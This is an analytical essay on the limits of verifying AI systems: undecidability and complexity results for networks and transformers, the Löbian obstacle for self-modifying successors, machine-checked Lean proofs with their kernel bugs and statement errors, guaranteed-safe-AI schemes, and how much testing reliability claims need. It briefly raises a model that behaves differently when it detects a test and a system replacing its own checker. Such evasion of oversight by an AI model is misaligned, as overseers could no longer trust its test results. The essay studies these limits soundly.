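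The claim does hold for some other updates. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 when the input is 0, and the update makes it treat 0 the way it used to treat 1. We can't tell what the program does with 1 from the fact that it is safe now, and no algorithm can work that out for every program. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which updates the system can make. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system to a small, fixed set of changes can escape the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. Developers can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs. This takes time, and if the new version starts work before the check ends, nobody knows until then whether it is safe.

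Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't help, because any supervisor capable enough for the job would be just as unverifiable. That argument assumes that the supervisor also rewrites itself, but developers don't have to build it that way.

### Finite systems

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with an *L*-bit input has 2^*L* possible inputs, so a tester could in principle run the judge on every one. But at eight bits per character, ten characters of text already allow about 10^24 inputs.

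They also write as if guaranteed halting were enough to make other properties decidable, but the input has to be limited as well. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs *X* for *n* steps, and misbehaves if *X* has halted by then. This program always halts, but whether it ever misbehaves depends on whether *X* ever halts. A fixed limit on the total number of steps, which they propose elsewhere, solves the problem because it also limits how much input the program can read.

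A checker can sometimes avoid trying every input by using the network's structure. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied whether any permitted input to such a network leads to an output in a given set, where linear inequalities define both the permitted inputs and the set of outputs. If the set contains the dangerous outputs, people want no permitted input to lead to it.

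They proved that this question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes", and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP question.

Guy Katz and colleagues had proposed the same result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Their evidence for a "yes" was an input that produces one of the specified outputs, and they gave no limit on how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given this list, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. Finding the right list is difficult because 300 ReLUs have about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive.

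To show that the problem is as hard as others in NP, the proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle might require that at least one of three statements is true, along with many similar conditions. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *x*₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add up the results, so anyone who could quickly check every network could quickly solve every puzzle. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but that doesn't help much with very large models.

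Large language models mostly use a design called the transformer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many practical questions have this form. Suppose a transformer should accept only messages in which a value follows every key. A checker can look for a message that breaks this rule and that the transformer still accepts. The difficulty depends on the restrictions:

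| Restriction | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None: texts of any length, unlimited precision | no | – |
| Precision grows slowly with the length of the text | no | – |
| Texts of at most *n* symbols | yes | NP-complete measured against *n*; NEXPTIME-complete measured against the number of digits in *n* |
| Texts of any length, a fixed number of bits per number | yes | at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |

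NEXPTIME is like NP, except that confirming a "yes" may take exponential time. Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits and accept texts of limited length, so an algorithm could decide the question for them, but it might need an enormous amount of computation.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites a stronger result from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analysed a simplified transformer in which each position in the text draws information from only one other position at a time. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows exponentially with the transformer's size in the worst case. NP-completeness leaves open whether a fast method exists, but this result rules one out. Deciding whether two such transformers accept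 the same texts is equally hard.

Small transformers can count extremely high. In one example from Bergsträßer and colleagues, a transformer accepts only texts that list the four-bit numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a separator after each entry. At each separator, the transformer looks back to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest text it accepts therefore has 16 entries. With *n* bits there are 2^*n* entries, although the transformer grows much more slowly. By arranging such lists in rows and adding conditions between the rows, Bergsträßer and colleagues get transformers whose shortest accepted text is at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols long. When *n* is 10, that minimum is a number with 309 digits, so a tester could try texts for a lifetime without finding one that the transformer accepts.

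Nobody will ever enter a text that long either, so this result matters less for models with a maximum input length. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters and may be easier to verify. They report substantial progress on verifying simpler networks, for which there is an annual competition, but say transformers still largely can't be verified.

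### What the theorems leave open

All these results apply to methods that must work in every case. Großmann accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but thinks they limit the prospects for a general procedure to certify alignment in open-ended use. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and calls perfect safety through machine learning "logically impossible", partly because verifying safety is as hard as the hardest problems in a class closely related to NP. But a hard class of problems can include many easy ones, so a result about the class can't show that any particular system is impossible to verify.

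Beckert and colleagues were able to verify their sorting program despite Rice's theorem because they needed a proof about only one program and could use everything they knew about how it worked.

A checker can also handle many programs if it sometimes gives no verdict. It is *sound* if it never approves a program that lacks the required property, and *complete* if it approves every program that has it. For example, a checker might approve a program only if the code contains no instruction that could delete files. This checker always finishes, because it only has to read the code, and it is sound, because it never approves a program that deletes files. It is not complete, because it doesn't approve some harmless programs, such as one with a delete instruction that never runs, but a programmer can usually rewrite those so that they pass.

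Sälzer and colleagues note that their theorems don't rule out incomplete methods, and that all existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete. Many are also unsound, which is worse because an unsound checker can approve a system that breaks the rule. A checker that rejects every program is sound, so a useful one must also approve enough of the programs people want. The theorems put no general limit on how many of those it can approve.

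Melo and colleagues propose making models easier to check by building them from parts that have the required property, using only operations that preserve it. For example, a model that should output the probability that a picture shows a cat might still output 1.2 after training. A designer can add a final step that forces every output to lie between 0 and 1, and then nobody has to examine the rest of the network to know that the output is in range. More generally, the system could run the judge on each output and replace any output the judge rejects with a safe default. This works for any model that always halts, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the judge is. For the contract summary, nobody knows how to write a judge that catches every misleading omission.

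Agents complicate this scheme. A language model normally stops when it produces a marker that ends the text, and developers also cap the length of each reply. Agent software calls the model repeatedly, so a cap on each reply doesn't limit the whole run, and a judge that approves each reply separately doesn't assess their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the whole run that eventually forces the agent into one of a few final states. They suggest about 32, few enough for specialists to examine each one. If halting is guaranteed, an algorithm could decide whether the agent is aligned, though they acknowledge that halting doesn't make it aligned.

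Alfonseca and colleagues object that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, since people want it for problems like epidemics and climate change, which fall outside the limits of formal verification. A time limit alone seems unlikely to do that, because it can be generous. Defining harm in an epidemic precisely enough for a judge program would be much harder, and would be difficult even if every program were easy to analyse.

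### Trusting a successor

A system that people can check might later design its own replacement. *Tiling agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. This raises the question of how the original agent could trust its descendants to keep its goals.

Suppose that a cautious system, *A*₀, acts only when it has proved from a set of axioms *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor, *A*₁, that follows the same rule. *A*₀ can't predict everything *A*₁ will do, so it needs a more abstract argument. *Vingean reflection* compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue. People could reasonably believe that it was trying to win, without predicting its moves, because they knew how it searched for them. *A*₀ might reason as follows:

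1. *A*₁ will act only if it has proved from *T* that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, everything *A*₁ does will be safe.

*A*₀ can't establish step 2 from *T*. Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any standard system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. If *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S*. Let *S* be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that all its proofs are correct, it could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

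Now let *S* be "this action by *A*₁ is safe". Unless *A*₀ can prove *S* without *A*₁'s help, it cannot prove that *A*₁'s proof of *S* would be reliable. This defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later studied how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents this as one part of keeping AI aligned with human interests if it becomes able to improve itself.

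The obstacle doesn't make *A*₁ dangerous. People who have their own reasons to trust *T* can accept all three steps, much as outsiders who trust a checker can prove things that the checker can't output. *A*₀ can't accept all three as long as it reasons only from *T*.

One partial solution is to give *A*₀ the axioms of *T* plus the assumption that *T*'s proofs are correct. *A*₀ can then approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But each generation must use weaker axioms than the one before, so if *A*₀ starts with a fixed number of these extra assumptions, its descendants eventually run out of them.

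Developers could also rely on tests instead of proof. Some coding agents already edit their own code, and their developers favour the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. They studied performance rather than safety, but their finding is a reason to doubt that testing one version reveals much about its descendants.

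A third possibility is to keep part of the system fixed. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if every self-modification must carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes. The people who install the proof checker can have their own grounds for trusting its axioms, so the system never has to justify them. The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker or adopt new axioms, so developers would have to prevent it from doing either.

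## Machine-checked proof of what a system produces and does

Beckert and colleagues needed about four person-months to prove one sorting program correct. AI systems now write much larger proofs in days, so effort is less of an obstacle than it was. What a proof can establish still depends on its subject. A proof might show that a single answer from an AI system is right, that a program the system wrote will always work, or that the system itself will behave safely in the world.

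A proof that an answer is correct has to establish only one claim. A program has to work on every possible input, so someone must write a specification that covers them all, but the programming language at least defines what each line does. Nobody has a complete definition of how patients, customers and machinery will respond to an AI system that acts in the world.

### How Lean checks a proof

In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language and a small program checks it. Most AI systems that do mathematics use a language called Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created it, illustrates it with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The formal statement begins with a definition: *n* is odd if there is some whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that *n* × *n* is odd too, the author has to supply a number that plays the role of *k* for the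 square. Since

*n* × *n* = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1,

the number 2*k*² + 2*k* will do. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that each step follows from a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem.

Authors rarely write out every step of a proof. They use commands called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble the full proof. A tactic can have bugs, and an AI system can write its own tactics, but the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of its source. Readers can therefore ignore the author's reputation, but they still have to trust the kernel and the axioms and read the statement being proved.

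### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalise it, for even numbers *n* from 6 upwards, by asking for primes *p* and *q* such that

*p* + *q* − *n* = 0.

In ordinary arithmetic this is the same condition, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and *p* = *q* = 3 meets the condition for every *n* on the list. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted a statement with this kind of flaw to a public checking service. All six kernels accepted the proof, which is valid for the statement he submitted. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and only one of them equalled 3 + 3.

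Other mistakes do less damage because they make the theorem false, so nobody can prove it. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A reader should mainly look for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, since a proof can still pass the check despite them.

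### The large proofs of 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines, over five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

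In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents broke the work into about 30,000 smaller statements and usually checked that each was true before trying to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case would work, but another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on the lemma, but Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof of it.

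The platform that coordinated the agents checked each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on, so two theorems could each have relied on the other without either check failing. The team rebuilt everything as a single Lean project, and the build would have failed if the final theorem had used a placeholder or any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. They also ran a second kernel, nanoda, and a tool that compares the theorem with a reference statement. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about it until he had seen it compile. He later compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

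Fermat's Last Theorem suits this kind of check because anyone who knows a little Lean can read the statement in a minute. The proof contains a vast number of definitions, but the statement doesn't use them, so a faulty definition can't weaken the result.

Groups describe symmetries, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no infinite family. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to put the proof into Lean in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines.

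The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification needs. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof, which had stood for forty years, depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

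The statement of the classification takes serious work to read because it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. An overly broad definition could still go undetected, for the same reason that the faulty Goldbach statement did.

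Both of those projects formalised theorems that people had already proved. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved a new one, the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. The models found the proof on 18 October and had it in Lean a day later. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October and, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described its manuscripts as "raw research data". It had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them, work that will take far longer than checking the proof did.

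Lean code attached to a paper is not always a proof of the paper's main result. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and a few days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found about 38 whose code never states the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining statements are wrong, but people hadn't checked them systematically.

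The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, and finds that the two do not correspond. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem still holds, provided its formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it herself.

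### An answer that anyone can check

Checking a result does not always require Lean. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) states the Jacobian conjecture for maps that use polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. One such map is (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a non-zero constant, a polynomial map can undo the original.

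In July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is a polynomial map. A reader can check it by multiplying out its Jacobian determinant to see that it is a nonzero constant, then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. A computer algebra program can do the arithmetic in moments. The check is the same whether the map came from a reliable system, an unreliable one or a lucky guess.

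Few results are as convenient as a counterexample. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release as settled by one, and most of the others need a general argument that covers infinitely many cases.

### Faults in the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, eventually gives 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", made with AI help, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, which let Kumar prove a contradiction and, from that, the negation of Collatz.

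Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug. More worryingly, the disproof had also passed nanoda, the second kernel. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who works on a rival proof assistant, compares a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura soon supplied some examples. An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is worth having, but users need current versions of both.

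A proof checker can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that exploits a mismatch between how Lean's logic and its compiler cut up a piece of text. Whoever writes the proof has to tell Lean to trust the compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Readers can see that axiom by printing the list of axioms, but not from a green tick in an editor.

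### Programs that AI systems write

After these bugs, Lean's developers released a kernel called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has been proved to have a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche can never accept a contradiction. This holds for every possible input, so it is a much stronger result than the check of any single proof. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, since it executes fewer instructions.

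The proof covers the program as written, but a compiler has to turn it into machine instructions, and other software has to run them. A bug in either could still produce a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug, so a user can run both and compare the answers.

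Implementations of differential privacy have had the same gap between mathematics and running code. Differential privacy protects people's records by adding random noise to statistics. The mathematics is sound, but real implementations leaked information because computers round their numbers. Lean (2026) cites SampCert, a set of noise generators with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof about the code that runs.

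Kernels and noise generators suit this approach because mathematicians can define exactly what they should do, whereas most office software has no formal specification. In 2025, AI systems were already fairly good at writing a program from such a definition and proving it correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% of those in Lean.

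### Bounds on a neural network

A neural network is also a program, so in principle people can prove things about it. One method follows a range of possible inputs through the network and works out how far the output can move. Take a tiny network that scores loan applications from income *x* and savings *y*, in some convenient units, and approves those with a positive score:

score = ReLU(*x* + *y*) − ReLU(*x* − *y*) + 0.7

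As before, a ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The bank's records are imprecise, so it knows only that one applicant's *x* lies between 2 and 3 and her *y* between 0 and 1. It wants to prove that she gets the loan for any values in those ranges.

1. *x* + *y* lies between 2 and 4, and *x* − *y* between 1 and 3. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
2. The lowest possible score is therefore at least 2 − 3 + 0.7 = −0.3, and the highest is at most 4 − 1 + 0.7 = 3.7.

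The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails. Yet the applicant would always get the loan, because on this range the score is 2*y* + 0.7, which is never below 0.7. The bound is loose because step 2 combines a value of the first term that occurs only at an income of 2 with a value of the second term that occurs only at an income of 3. If the bank splits the income range at 2.5 and repeats the calculation on each half, the lower bound rises to 0.2 both times, and the proof succeeds.

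Practical tools use tighter bounds and split more cleverly, but they face the same trade-off. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked networks of 300 ReLUs that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It proved, for example, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed, the networks checked never advise that the way is clear. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual verification competition, can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove a much narrower property, that no small change to the pixels of one particular image will change its label, and each new image needs its own proof.

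Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and the properties worth proving about them are also harder to state. The aircraft property is easy to state because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can yet state a rule against misleading summaries in terms of quantities like these.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about what an AI system does in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued that such proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A powerful, untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets human requirements, and people would run the program only if a simple checker accepted the proof. If a neural network had learned something useful, other tools would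 extract the algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

Work on that last step has barely begun. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick out the largest of a few numbers, a task a programmer could code in one line. The better they understood how a transformer worked, the shorter they could make a proof that still gave a useful bound.

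Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme with three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

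The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm per year.

An AI system that controls an insulin pump might have the specification that a dose must never take the patient's blood glucose below 4 units. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 1 to 3 units. If the patient's glucose is 9, the verifier can approve a dose of 1.5, because even the strongest response leaves it at 9 − (1.5 × 3) = 4.5.

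Now suppose she has just been for a run, which makes her more sensitive to insulin. Each unit lowers her glucose by 4, so the dose takes her down to 3. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong about her. Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs are about symbols and cannot establish that the symbols describe the physical world. He adds that the threats people worry about most are far harder to model than a pump. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a detailed model of the human body.

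Proponents accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, but reply that engineers in aviation and nuclear power already rely on such guarantees, and that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. For example, the pump's designers could allow for a drop of up to 5 per unit. The verifier would then approve no more than 1 unit, which is safe after a run but too little on most other days. The designers could also have the pump switch to a simple backup when its readings disagree with the model's predictions, but this wouldn't undo a dose already given.

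Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, offer a way to choose the margin. Their system keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and weighs them by the evidence. Before each action, it looks for a still-plausible hypothesis that predicts a high chance of harm, and it blocks the action if that chance is too high. They prove that, under certain conditions, this limits the risk under the true hypothesis, even though nobody knows which one that is. One condition is that the true hypothesis is among those the system keeps. If none of the pump's hypotheses allows for exercise, the bound can fail just as the simpler proof did.

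Dickson also doubted that AI would advance quickly enough to help. He was wrong about proof writing, since AI systems did most of the work on the Fermat proof and con-leche, and a verifier would need work of that kind. But his main objection was to the world model, which none of the 2026 proofs needed. The scheme looks most promising for machines like the pump, where people can measure how the world responds and leave a margin for error. For an agent that negotiates supply contracts by email, the world model would have to predict what the people it negotiates with will do.

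## How much testing a reliability claim needs

When nobody can prove how a system will behave, people can still run it many times and count the failures. Even if it never fails in testing, its true failure rate may be above zero. The highest plausible rate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests passed, so modest reliability claims need relatively few tests, while very strong ones need more than is practical to run.

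### What a clean run of tests implies

Suppose a firm's lawyers check a model's summaries of 1,000 contracts and find no serious errors. The model may still have faults, since the firm could have been lucky. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of contracts and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

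(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 contracts the exact limit is 0.299%, and 3/*n* gives 0.3%. If the firm summarises 5,000 contracts a year, its perfect test record can't rule out 15 bad summaries a year.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. If the lawyers had found one failure, the limit would have been about 4.7/*n*, and the firm would have needed nearly 1,600 contracts to make the same claim.

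Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred to calculate how long a program will keep working. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing nothing about its failure rate and updates on the evidence by Bayes' theorem. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a chance of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

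of lasting another *t* hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the observer wants to be 95% sure, she can look only about 53 hours ahead.

### One failure in a billion hours

Passenger aircraft have to meet a much higher standard. Regulators require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that working life at 100 million to a billion flights, which implies about one failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even if a system just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft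 has many critical systems.

By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, to support this claim. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1,141,550 years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but they thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

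Developers could try to get there sooner by fixing each bug as it appears. Butler and Finelli examined this approach using data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

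Testing goes faster when a system gets few inputs in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in about 16 months. Testing an AI system that makes one important decision a day can take longer, because somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes more time than producing it. For example, a model can summarise a thousand contracts in an hour, but a lawyer would need weeks to check the summaries.

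### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

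No car is perfect, so the paper also calculates how many miles are needed to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that it is 20% lower than human drivers' rate.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
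| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileages in the bottom row, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release through test drives alone, and they suggested pilot studies on the road as an intermediate step.

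Since then, the robotaxi company Waymo has driven about as far as their minimum, reporting a total of 270 million miles in September 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's data for the first 220.6 million miles show 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. A difference that large takes far fewer miles to establish than a 20% improvement would. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

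This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries, but weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo's comparison groups them with serious injuries. At the national rate from 2013, 220 million miles of driving would result in about 2.4 deaths on average. Even if the cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have a 9% chance of going that far without a death.

Being as safe as a human driver may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 road deaths a year in Germany, down from 3,200, would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. They say people widely accept a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Showing that a car's death rate is 100 times lower would take at least 27.5 billion miles of driving.

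### What counts as a trial

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, and that testers notice every failure. An AI system can easily violate all three.

Suppose the firm's 1,000 contracts came from 100 templates, each used ten times with different names and dates. If the model handles one contract correctly, it will probably handle the other nine from that template correctly too. The firm then has closer to 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3% instead of 0.3%.

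Running many copies of a model speeds up testing only if they get different work, because the copies share the same faults. In use, if one copy mishandles an unusual clause, the others will tend to mishandle it too, whereas a team of lawyers would make more varied mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Multiplying the agents' failure rates, as if they failed independently, would badly underestimate the risk that they all fail at once.

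The trials also have to resemble the work the system will do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its surroundings, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. If 1% of the firm's contracts have handwritten amendments, which the model always misses, and none of these were in the test, the model can get a perfect score and an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate when the real rate is at least 1%. Waymo's record is similarly limited, because its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). A model that acts differently when it detects a test would be a harder case, because even a perfectly representative set of contracts wouldn't help.

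If the lawyers catch only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. When the model is about as good as they are, they may have no idea what share they catch.

They also need to agree on what a failure is. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. They count an abstention or a handoff to a person as a success if the system found that it lacked support for a conclusion. This is sensible, as long as the firm also records how often the system abstains.

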